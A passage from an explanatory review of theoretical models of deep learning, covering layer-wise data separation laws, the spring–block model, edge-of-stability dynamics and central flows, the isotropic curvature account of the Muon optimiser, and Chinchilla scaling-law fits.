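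According to He and Su, one reason equal factors might be useful is that they make the total reduction in D least sensitive to disturbances in the weights. Suppose two layers together reduce D to 4% of its original value, and a disturbance adds a small amount ε to each layer's factor. If each layer multiplies D by 0.2, the product of the factors rises by about 0.4ε. If one layer multiplies D by 0.04 and the other leaves it unchanged, the product rises by about 1.04ε. But this argument assumes the same ε in every layer, which He and Su admit is unlikely, and it doesn't explain how gradient descent would find the equal division.

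The evidence for the law is also more selective than the word "law" suggests. For their main comparison of optimisers, He and Su trained networks at several learning rates and kept the one that fitted the law best. These results show that networks can follow the law, but are much weaker evidence that they usually do. However, other experiments at three fixed learning rates also agreed with the law. Most of the networks were small, and each learned from 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels.

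He and Su's own experiments include several exceptions to the law. It is often unclear without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each neuron's values across the mini-batch. In residual networks, where connections skip over groups of layers, the law holds for whole groups and not for single layers, and it is less clear in deeper networks. Convolutional networks follow it only if the modeller balances depth, filter size and other settings. He and Su did not find it in BERT, a language model.

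They also measured the law's fit by the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number. This test is not very demanding, because any curve that falls fairly steadily will score well. The correlation was between −0.997 and −1 in their main examples, and it was still −0.971 in a network that they present as breaking the law. The plots are therefore more informative than the correlations.

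The network with the correlation of −0.971 came from an experiment on generalisation. He and Su trained one 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 normally and another in two stages, first the lower ten layers and then the upper ten, with the other half frozen each time. Both networks fitted all their training images, but the first, which followed the law, had a test accuracy of 23.9%, compared with 19.7% for the second. This is only one comparison, and freezing half a network could lower its test accuracy for other reasons.

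### Why linear networks can obey it

He and Su left the cause of the law open. They thought any explanation would have to involve nonlinear activation functions, because linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged. But Shi and colleagues, in their paper on the spring–block model, cite 2023 work that proved a version of the law for certain deep linear networks.

The two claims are compatible because they are based on different measures of separation. Shi and colleagues add up the variance within classes in all directions and divide by the total variance between classes. Suppose two classes are centred at −1 and 1 on a horizontal axis, and the examples within each class have a variance of 0.01 horizontally and 1 vertically. Suppose also that each layer applies a linear operation that halves vertical distances and leaves horizontal ones unchanged.

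| After this many layers | He and Su's D | Ratio of total variances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

He and Su's measure counts only variation in directions that distinguish the classes, which this layer doesn't change. The ratio of total variances also counts the irrelevant vertical variation, which shrinks by a factor of four at each layer. A linear network whose layers all stretch and shrink the same directions by similar amounts therefore shows nearly equal progress on that ratio. So the proofs don't explain the pattern He and Su found in nonlinear networks, and anyone who cites the law has to say which measure it refers to.

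### A similar law for language models

Language models don't sort inputs into a few classes, so He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, needed another measure. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an identification number. He and Su took each layer's representation of a text and used linear regression to predict the number of the next token. The prediction residual, PR, is the fraction of the variance that the regression fails to explain. They found that

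PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) PR₁

in a wide range of models, including GPT-2, several versions of Llama, and Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. In a model with a billion parameters, the pattern appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. He and Su conclude that every layer contributes equally and that a model has achieved half of its predictive ability by its middle layer.

The law fails for some models trained on tasks other than next-token prediction. BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words, don't follow it when He and Su test them on predicting the next token, and follow it only noisily when tested on filling in missing words. T5, which learns to restore missing stretches of text, doesn't follow it on either test. He and Su suggest that this may help explain why next-token prediction works better as a training task, but the law could also be easier to see in models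 trained on the task the measure uses.

There are two larger problems. First, the identification numbers are mostly arbitrary, so predicting token 5,001 when the answer is token 5,000 counts as nearly perfect even if the two tokens are unrelated. A regression on these numbers can improve steadily without showing how well the model predicts words. Second, the improvement can be tiny. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the residual falls by only about 7% over the 12 layers. Across such a small range, an exponential curve differs from a straight line by less than 0.1%, so the measurements could hardly show whether each layer reduces the residual by the same factor or by the same amount.

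Layers appear to contribute less evenly when measured with the logit lens, which applies a language model's own output step to a middle layer to read off the token it would predict at that point. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct token typically appears around the middle layers and that later layers mainly raise its probability. Because this measure uses the prediction the model would actually make, it seems a better guide to what the layers contribute than He and Su's residual. The claim that all layers contribute equally should probably be limited to that residual.

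### Springs, blocks and friction

The laws of data separation and next-token prediction are empirical. The spring–block model of Shi and colleagues provides an underlying structure for the law of data separation, and is also meant to describe the many networks that do not follow that law.

In the spring-block model, a row of blocks sits on a rough table, joined by identical springs. The first spring is attached to a wall, and someone pulls the free end of the last spring out to a fixed distance and holds it there. Each part of the chain stands for something in a network.

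| Chain | Network |
|---|---|
| A spring | A layer |
| The stretch of the spring | How much that layer improves the separation, on a logarithmic scale |
| The total distance pulled | The separation achieved by the whole network |
| Friction between block and table | Nonlinearity of the activation function |
| Random shaking | Randomness in training |

Let x_i be the position of block i. With enough damping to prevent the blocks from oscillating, each one moves according to

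γ dx_i/dt = k(x_{i+1} − 2x_i + x_{i−1}) + εξ_i(t) − friction

where γ is the damping, k is the stiffness of the springs, and ξ_i is a random force with strength ε. If d_i is the stretch of spring i, the first term on the right is k(d_{i+1} − d_i), the difference between the pulls from the two sides. A block stays still unless the total force on it exceeds the friction. The friction can differ by direction, and has a maximum of μ_R against movement to the right, towards the pulled end, and μ_L against movement to the left.

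Without friction, every block moves until the pulls on it are equal, so all the springs stretch by the same amount. This corresponds to the law of data separation, and friction is what disturbs it. As someone pulls the chain open without shaking it, each block slides to the right until friction can hold it, which happens when

k(d_{i+1} − d_i) = μ_R

Each spring therefore stretches μ_R/k more than the one before it. For seven blocks and eight springs with k = 1, μ_R = 0.2 and a total stretch of 8, the average stretch is 1, and the stretches increase from 0.3 at the wall to 1.7 at the pulled end. If each stretch is the decrease in the natural logarithm of the ratio of variances across a layer, the first layer reduces the ratio by 26% and the last by 82%.

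Now shake the blocks hard. Each one slides back and forth and spends about half its time moving in each direction, so it feels an average friction of half the difference between μ_R and μ_L. The blocks stop drifting when

k(d_{i+1} − d_i) = (μ_R − μ_L)/2

With μ_L = 0.4, the right-hand side is −0.1, and each spring is now shorter than the one before it.

| Spring, counted from the wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
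|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friction, no shaking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Friction, strong shaking | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Shaking reverses the order because a block that slides more easily to the right than to the left gradually moves right when shaken randomly. This stretches the springs near the wall and relaxes those near the pulled end. With weaker shaking, a run of limited length produces a result between those in the last two rows, and at some level of shaking the springs stretch about equally.

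In the spring–block model, every layer contributes equally only when there is no friction or when friction and shaking happen to balance. If networks behave the same way, this would help explain why He and Su got their clearest results after choosing among learning rates, since the learning rate helps control the randomness of training.

### How well the chain matches networks

Shi and colleagues compared the chain with networks they had trained on handwritten digits, in which all four ways of adding randomness moved the work towards the early layers. They controlled nonlinearity with LeakyReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives ordinary ReLU. For each kind of randomness, they combined different slopes with different levels of randomness and averaged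 ten training runs per combination.

The resulting phase diagrams showed how the layers shared the work at each combination of nonlinearity and noise. They all had the same general pattern as the chain's diagram of friction against shaking. With enough noise, the early layers did more of the work than the late ones, as in the strongly shaken chain. In *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* (Morsch, 2025), a University of Basel news article, Shi calls the agreement "almost uncanny".

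However, the agreement is only qualitative. The model has no formula for how much friction corresponds to a LeakyReLU slope of 0.5, or how much shaking corresponds to a dropout rate of 10%, so someone comparing the diagrams can stretch the axes to make them line up. The agreement is still meaningful, because stretching an axis can't turn an increase into a decrease.

Shi and colleagues also used the model to choose an intervention. In a network whose later layers did too much of the work, they increased the noise by using more dropout. The layers then shared the work more evenly, as the model predicts, and test accuracy rose. The more even sharing supports the model, but the gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because engineers were using dropout to improve test accuracy long before anyone measured how layers share the work. To show that even sharing itself improves accuracy, an experimenter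 would have to produce it in several ways, including some that don't normally improve accuracy. Ivan Dokmanić, who led the research, is more confident, and told Morsch that dividing the work equally among the layers is known to improve performance.

### The asymmetric friction

The most questionable part of the model is the difference between μ_R and μ_L. If the two were equal, the average friction under strong shaking would be zero and the springs would stretch equally. Noise could then make the layers contribute equally, but it could never make the early layers contribute more than the late ones. The early layers do contribute more in networks with a lot of noise, so the chain can reproduce this behavior only if μ_L is greater than μ_R.

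This makes the asymmetry an adjustable part of the model, and its direction is chosen to match the networks. Shi and colleagues have not derived it from gradient descent, so the reversal at high noise shouldn't count as a prediction in the way that minority collapse does. The assumption can still be tested, because the same direction has to work for every source of noise, and in the experiments it did.

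The equations have other consequences that don't depend on the asymmetry. Noise should have no effect on how a linear network divides the work among its layers, because a chain without friction settles into equal stretches whether or not anyone shakes it. The equations also predict an effect of depth. If a chain has twelve springs instead of eight, with the friction still at 0.2 and the total stretch still at 8, and nobody shakes it, the pull runs out before it reaches the wall. The last nine springs stretch by amounts from about 0.1 to 1.7, and the first three don't stretch at all. Adding layers to a strongly nonlinear network with little training noise should therefore leave its earliest layers nearly idle. An experimenter could test this by training the same kind of network at several depths.

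Without shaking, the stretch increases by the same amount from each spring in the chain to the next, so the logarithm of the separation ratio, plotted against depth, should form part of a parabola. A measured curve with a sharp corner would count against the model, even if most of the separation happened in the later layers.

The chain's springs and blocks are identical, so the model suits networks whose layers are alike. The networks in the phase diagrams were small and met this condition, but many image networks don't, because they mix layers of different widths and types. A modeller could give each spring its own stiffness and each block its own friction, but the model would then have more adjustable parameters than the network has layers and could fit almost any curve.

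Large language models fit the spring-block model better than image networks in one way, because most of them stack many blocks of layers with the same structure. In July 2025, Morsch reported that the Basel group planned to apply its method to them soon. The group would first need a suitable measure of separation. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible answers instead of ten classes, and He and Su's residual changes so little from layer to layer in a model like GPT-1 that it might not distinguish a stretched chain from a slack one.

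## Models of the optimiser: the edge of stability and the isotropic curvature model

In the spring–block model, the optimiser appears only as a source of random shaking. Other theorists model the optimiser's steps. Research on the edge of stability started from an unexplained regularity in those steps, and theorists have since explained most of it. Su started from Muon, an optimiser that works well for unclear reasons, and asked what the loss would have to look like for Muon's steps to be the best ones.

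### Why long steps diverge

Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

If a is less than 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and each step brings x closer to the bottom. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands higher up the opposite side.

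*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With η = 0.09, the threshold 2/η is 22.2. The factor for the steep direction is −0.8, so about 11% of the starting distance is left after ten steps. With η = 0.11, the threshold drops to 18.2, the factor becomes −1.2, and the distance grows sixfold in ten steps.

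Near any point, a network's loss is approximately quadratic. Its largest curvature there is the sharpness S, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Standard convergence proofs assume that S stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

### Sharpness settles at the threshold

Cohen and colleagues tested that assumption with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, its sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they would in a bowl, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then began falling again, though unevenly, whereas in a bowl training would have failed. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

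The same thing happened across a range of architectures and tasks. Cohen and colleagues also trained a network until its sharpness had settled at 200, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold became 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again, and stopped at the new threshold. With one common form of momentum, in which each step continues a fraction β of the previous one, the sharpness instead settled at (2 + 2β)/η, which is the threshold for a bowl under that method. At β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this threshold is 380.

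Very small steps would keep training below the threshold but make it slow. One network needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate that kept it stable throughout and only 1,000 at a larger one. When a VGG network was trained in infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009.

In ordinary training with mini-batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although large learning rates and small batches both keep it lower. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had observed this earlier, and in 2020 they more or less conjectured the full-batch result.

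### How training stabilises itself

A loss with two variables is enough to show why training survives:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

This is a valley. The variable x is the distance from the valley floor, y is the curvature across the valley, and ε is a small positive number that makes the floor slope gently down towards larger y, where the valley is narrower. Gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηy)·x(t)  and  y(t+1) = y(t) + η(ε − ½x²)

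with x and y on the right taken at step t. Let η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. While x is tiny, y rises by 0.003 per step. Once y passes 2/η, which is about 6.67, x starts to flip sign at every step and grow. When x is more than √(2ε), or about 0.14, from the floor, ε − ½x² becomes negative and y falls. Soon y is below 6.67 again, x shrinks, and the cycle restarts.

High on the valley wall, the quickest way down leads partly towards the wider part of the valley. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this is a general property of gradient descent. The usual quadratic approximation misses it because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. In the cubic approximation, a displacement of x along the sharpest direction adds the term ½x²∇S to the gradient, so a step downhill also reduces the sharpness. If α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness,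 and β now stands for |∇S|², the two effects balance at

x² = 2α/β

Damian and colleagues note that a change of variables turns their equations into the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model. Oscillations grow when sharpness is high and then reduce it, just as predators multiply when prey is plentiful and then reduce its numbers.

They also proved that their equations track gradient descent under fairly mild conditions, so self-stabilisation is closer to a derivation than to a phenomenological model. But they assumed that the sharpness would keep rising if nothing stopped it, and they considered only one direction at the threshold, while in real training several often reach it.

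### The central flow

With several unstable directions, the oscillations interact and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to follow each oscillation and modelled only the average path. Averaged over time, the part of the gradient that flips sign cancels and the part proportional to x² remains:

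dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w is the averaged weights and σ² is the average of x². This equation doesn't determine σ². Cohen and colleagues chose the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η, because that is where it stays in experiments. That value is σ² = 2α/β, the balance point from the self-stabilisation equations. The Londons similarly set a quantity to zero because of how superconductors behave. The rest of the argument is derived approximately from gradient descent, so the central flow is only partly a phenomenological model.

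In the valley example, the flow raises y to 6.67 and then holds it there, with σ² = 0.02. If several directions are at the threshold, similar conditions determine the size of the oscillations in all of them.

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and the sequence model Mamba. The tasks were small, a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem. They started the flow and the optimiser from the same weights and compared them during training. The flow generally stayed close to the optimiser's path through weight space, and it predicted both the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. An equation without the sharpness term followed a different path. This test is much harder than those used for most coarse models of deep learning, because the flow has no constants to fit and has to predict the weights themselves.

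The theory's predictions get worse at large learning rates, with activation functions that have a corner, such as ReLU, and after very large spikes. They are often worse for cross-entropy than for squared error. The theory covers only full-batch training, and calculating the flow takes too much compute for large networks.

Cohen and colleagues extended the method to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. In one experiment, they removed the sharpness-reducing term from the flow. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. The oscillations therefore help RMSProp by steering it to regions where it can take larger steps.

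In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derives the central flow by taking a limit, without choosing σ² to match experiments. Berthier writes the loss as a steep valley plus a slope of size ε and lets ε shrink to zero. The oscillations then take a step or two, the cycles of sharpness take about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the last two take about 100 and 10,000 steps. These timescales are far enough apart for Berthier to separate the three processes, and the slowest is the central flow.

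The calculation is not a proof, because Berthier does not bound the error. It also assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the threshold, which is false for some artificial losses. Still, ε is the small parameter in the derivation of the central flow, as the distance from the transition temperature was for the Ginzburg–Landau equation.

### Why sharpness rises at all

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises. The deep linear network of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli suggests part of the answer. If a mode has strength s, the network has learned an amount a of it, and the weights in the two layers are equal, then the sharpness for that mode is the larger of s − a and 3a − s. For s = 4, the sharpness starts near 4, falls to 2 when the network has learned half the mode, and rises to 8 when it has learned all of it. It rises because the two weights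 are multiplied together, so a small change to one affects the output more when the other is large.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs that sharpness rises in two-layer linear networks and a few other simple models. Simon and colleagues report that the rise still has no quantitative explanation in realistic nonlinear networks.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, mostly versions of momentum, and learning rates from one ten-millionth upwards. They adjusted the learning rates to account for momentum making steps longer. Below the threshold, the sharpness curves for the ten optimisers almost coincided, but their shape differed between a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. The rise in sharpness therefore seems to depend on the network and the data, while the optimiser determines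 where it stops. Lee and Lee did not test optimisers such as Adam that scale each weight's step separately, so the conclusion may not extend to them.

*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpness rises more with larger training sets, deeper networks and larger batches. Sharpening may also have more than one cause. In the exactly solvable linear network of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), label noise that is uneven across outputs produces a different kind of sharpening.

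### Muon

Research on the edge of stability studies the path a given optimiser takes, while *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (Su, 2025) studies which single step would be best.

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and the gradient for a matrix W is another matrix G of the same shape. As with the modes of a deep linear network, the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Gradient descent changes the weights along each pair in proportion to that strength. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, changes them equally along every pair:

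W → W − ηUVᵀ

In practice, Muon works on a running average of recent gradients and uses a fast approximation to UVᵀ. Engineers usually train embeddings, biases and output layers with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

In one set of scaling experiments, Muon needed about 52% of the computation that a well-tuned AdamW needed to reach the same performance. It spread quickly, and by July 2025 the developers of Kimi K2 had used a version of it to train that trillion-parameter model. Its success is puzzling because it discards the gradient's singular values, which measure how steeply the loss falls along each pair of singular directions. If a gradient has singular values 26 and 7, Muon takes equal steps along both pairs, although the loss falls almost four times as steeply along the first.

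### Deriving the isotropic curvature model

Let u_i be the input that W receives from training example i. Changing W to W − Q changes the layer's output for that example by −Qu_i. Su splits the resulting change in the loss into a linear part and a remainder. Averaged over the examples, the linear part is −Tr(QGᵀ), which is minus the sum of the products of matching entries in Q and G. The remainder contains all the effects of curvature, and Su simplifies it with three assumptions:

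1. The directions in which the loss curves have nothing to do with the direction of Qu_i. The remainder is then about |Qu_i|² times the average curvature over all directions.
2. That average depends only on the length of Qu_i. Its direction makes no difference, and neither does the layer's current output. The remainder becomes a function H(r) of the length r = |Qu_i|.
3. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. An average over random unit vectors ζ can then replace the average over training examples.

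The best update is the Q that minimises

−Tr(QGᵀ) + average of H(|Qζ|)

The isotropic curvature model, which Su calls phenomenological, reduces the curvature of a network with billions of weights to a single function of one variable. The argument for isotropy is that these networks are enormous, start from random weights and are not designed to favour any direction. Isotropy may be a reasonable assumption at the start of training, but a network learns features by coming to favour some directions over others.

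Since the model treats all directions alike, the best Q has the same pairs of directions as G. Only its singular values, q_1, q_2 and so on, remain to be chosen.

### Three curvature functions

If H(r) = cr², the average is c/n times the sum of the q_i², where the q_i are the singular values of the update and n is the number of inputs to the layer. The model's objective is smallest at q_i = ng_i/(2c), where g_i is the matching singular value of the gradient. The best update is therefore proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent.

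If H(r) = cr⁴, large changes cost more. The condition for the minimum is

q_i³ + Dq_i = n(n + 2)g_i/8c,  with D = ½(q_1² + q_2² + …)

For example, if n = 2, c = 2 and the gradient has singular values 26 and 7, the right-hand sides are 13 and 3.5. The solution is q_1 = 2 and q_2 = 1, which makes D = 2.5, since 8 + 5 = 13 and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The update is still larger in the direction where the gradient is larger, but the ratio between the two singular values falls from 3.7 to 2. Su proves that whenever H grows faster than r², in the sense that H(√x) is a convex function of x, the best update keeps the singular values in order and brings their ratios closer to 1.

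Suppose that H is almost flat up to some length r₀ and very steep beyond it. If an update changes the output by less than r₀, a larger change would reduce the loss further with almost no increase in H. Beyond r₀, H rises steeply. The best update therefore changes the output by exactly r₀ whatever the direction of the input, which requires all the singular values of Q to be equal, as they are in Muon's update. Su proves that equal singular values are optimal if H has a sharp enough kink. If H grows faster than r² but has no kink, they are optimal only when the gradient's singular values are already equal.

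### Measuring H in GPT-2

Su estimated H for the small version of GPT-2, an early language model. For each layer, Su drew 100 random changes to the weights and applied them to 300 news texts of 100 tokens each. Su rescaled every change so that it moved the layer's output by a chosen distance r, then measured how far the loss departed from its linear approximation. This gave 2.97 million measurements for each value of r.

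Up to r ≈ 3, H(r)/r² was nearly constant, so H was close to quadratic. Beyond that, H grew roughly as r to the power 2.2 in a typical layer. The fitted exponents for one fully connected layer and one attention layer were 2.39 and 2.50. There was no sign of a kink. Su concludes that bringing the singular values closer together, as Muon does, is right, but that making them equal is not strictly optimal.

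That conclusion is generous to Muon. In the fourth-power case, the condition for the minimum implies that the update reduces the ratio between two singular values by a factor of

(q_i² + D)/(q_j² + D)

D is at least half of q_i², so this factor is always less than 3. If H grows as r^p, the upper bound on the factor is p − 1, which is only 1.5 when p = 2.5. A gradient with singular values in the ratio 100 to 1 should then get an update with a ratio of at least 67 to 1, whereas Muon makes the ratio 1 to 1.

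The effect is even smaller when many directions matter. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and its gradient has 500 singular values of 26 and 500 of 7. D is then so large that even a fourth-power H changes the ratio only from 3.71 to 3.70. With the curvature Su measured, the model's optimal update is much closer to gradient descent than to Muon. The correction is in the right direction, but most of Muon's success must come from something the model leaves out.

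### Uneven curvature

Isotropy is the most obvious assumption to doubt, and Su's measurement could not test it because the measurement averages over random directions. If Su's assumptions held exactly, all small changes to W of the same size would meet the same curvature. Evidence from the edge of stability is against this. Full-batch training usually has only a few directions at the stability threshold, out of thousands or millions, so those few are far sharper than the rest.

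Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, tested this more directly. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with Muon, and compared the steps at points where the two runs had reached the same validation loss. The steps were about the same size and had similar linear effects on the loss, but the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times as high as along Muon's.

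Their explanation is that gradients tend to line up with sharp directions, while Muon spreads its step more evenly over sharp and flat ones. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient is ten times larger in the sharp one. The average curvature is then (100 × 100 + 1 × 1)/101, or about 99, along the gradient, and 50.5 along a step that moves equally in both directions. Wang and colleagues prove that Muon does better than gradient descent on certain quadratic losses with uneven curvature, whereas in Su's model gradient descent is optimal for a quadratic loss. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) cites another study, which found that Muon puts a larger share of its update into low-curvature directions than AdamW does.

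Wang and colleagues also found that a quadratic approximation predicted the fall in the loss well. For Muon, the loss fell slightly more than predicted. Faster-than-quadratic growth would have made it fall less, so this growth, which is central to Su's model, seems to matter little for steps of the size that Muon takes.

Another limitation is that the model covers only one step. The RMSProp experiment showed that a step can speed up later training by moving the weights to a flatter region. A model that scores each step by its immediate effect on the loss leaves out this benefit.

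### Other explanations and later tests

Many theorists explain Muon without using average curvature. They look for the step that most reduces the linear approximation of the loss while changing the layer's output by no more than a fixed amount for any input of length 1. This constraint caps the largest singular value of Q. Raising the other singular values to the cap still satisfies the constraint and reduces the approximation further, so all of them end up equal. The derivation is short and gives exactly Muon's update, but it assumes the constraint that makes the singular values equal.

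*When Is Muon Optimal?* (Xu, 2026) connects this account to Su's. Xu first lets the lengths of the inputs vary instead of placing them all on one sphere. If the lengths vary continuously, even by a tiny amount, they blur the kink in H, and full equalisation is no longer exactly optimal unless the gradient's singular values were already equal. A slightly blurred kink hardly changes the loss, however, so equalisation remains nearly optimal, which is good enough in practice. Xu then replaces the average over input directions with the worst case, and Muon's update becomes optimal again for any full-rank gradient. Equalisation therefore looks more like protection against the worst input than the best choice for an average one.

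Another group of theorists argues that Muon learns rare associations in the data more evenly than Adam does. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues also found that Muon's curvature advantage over Adam grew as they made artificial training data more unbalanced.

Su's claim about ordering is easier to test than the claim about curvature, and it helped prompt a new optimiser called Freon. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) introduces Freon, which replaces each singular value g with g^(1−2c), up to an overall scale. Setting c = 0 gives gradient descent, and c = ½ gives Muon. When c is above ½, the order of the singular values reverses. For example, with c = 2/3 and singular values of 26 and 7, the weaker direction moves about 1.5 times as far as the stronger one. For GPT-2, the best values of c were between ½ and 1, which contradicts Su's theorem that the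 best update keeps the original order.

Shumaylov and colleagues then built a deliberately absurd optimiser, Kaon, that replaces the singular values with random numbers. It performed about as well as Muon. Deleting the largest singular values improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon. They conclude that the exact singular values matter little as long as the largest ones don't dominate and the step size is well tuned. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports a similar result in a small image network, where most of Muon's benefit to the conditioning of the weights seemed to come from suppressing the largest singular values.

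The gains from reversing the order are tiny. In *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) continued training small language models in 30 settings. Compared with Muon, Freon lowered the final loss by an average of 0.022% of its value before the extra training. A simpler method, which gives one weight to the few strongest directions and a larger one to all the others, lowered it by 0.073% to 0.147%. These results are evidence against Su's ordering theorem as a description of real training, but they show that an engineer who followed it might lose very little.

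Chaitanya and colleagues also found that about 94–97% of the directions in Muon's averaged gradient were too weak to distinguish individually from mini-batch noise, but that together these directions agreed with a gradient calculated from separate data. This is a reason to doubt that a large singular value means a promising direction, since a direction can be useful even if its singular value in one noisy gradient is small. Su's model treats G as exact, and Su lists noisy gradients among the things a better version should include.

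*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in small language-model runs but lost to it in a comparable small vision transformer. Su suggests that H may differ between layers and between problems, and that this could explain why Muon's advantage varies. Measuring H in both kinds of network would test this explanation. If H grows just as fast in the vision transformer as in the language models, the explanation is wrong.

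## Models of data structure and the scaling of loss

Coarse models of the layers and the optimiser include very little detail about the data. Other theorists use the structure of the data to explain scaling laws, the power laws that relate a network's test loss to its size and the amount of training data.

### The Chinchilla law and its re-analysis

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (weights). They fitted the final losses with an empirical law,

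L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the costs of a finite model and finite data. If α is 0.35, doubling the size of the model removes about a fifth of the size term, and halving that term takes a model about seven times as large.

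Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. They used this formula and two other methods, then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gave different results from the other two methods, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the difference in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

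| Quantity | Original fit | Re-analysis (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

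Stopping early also made the error bars far too narrow. The best model size grows as a power of the computing budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

The two fits predict nearly the same losses. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original gives 1.92 and the re-analysis 1.97. But in the original, limited data accounts for 0.14 of that loss and limited size for 0.09, while in the re-analysis each accounts for about 0.08. Two fits can therefore have different exponents and still predict similar losses.

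### Fitting in 2026

Fitting these laws is still difficult. *Skaling* (2026) explains that E is especially hard to estimate because changes in the other constants can compensate for an error in it, so very different sets of constants fit almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual precaution of repeating the fit from a grid of starting points and keeping the best result. For the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, the grid has 4,500 points.

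In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show how much the fitted exponents depend on the choice of formula. Leaving out E, as some earlier researchers did, changes the size exponent of the Pythia language models by a factor of nearly two. When they fitted a separate curve to each model size in the Chinchilla data, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and the squared error fell to about a sixth, though the fit used many more constants. They recommend replacing the formula with a small neural network trained on the measured losses. The network predicted held-out losses better, but it has no exponents for a theorist to explain.

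Instead of using the formula, some engineers train models of several sizes with the same computing budget, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the estimated best size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this method is biased even on artificial data without noise. When applied to published data for Llama 3, it underestimates the best size, an error that would waste an estimated $1.4 million of computing.

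The practical advice has held up better than the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original guidance on dividing a compute budget between model size and training data still holds under various changes to the analysis. Engineers can therefore rely on the law more safely than theorists, who need accurate exponents.

### The quantization model

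Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. The model also assumes that the frequency of the k-th quantum follows a power law:

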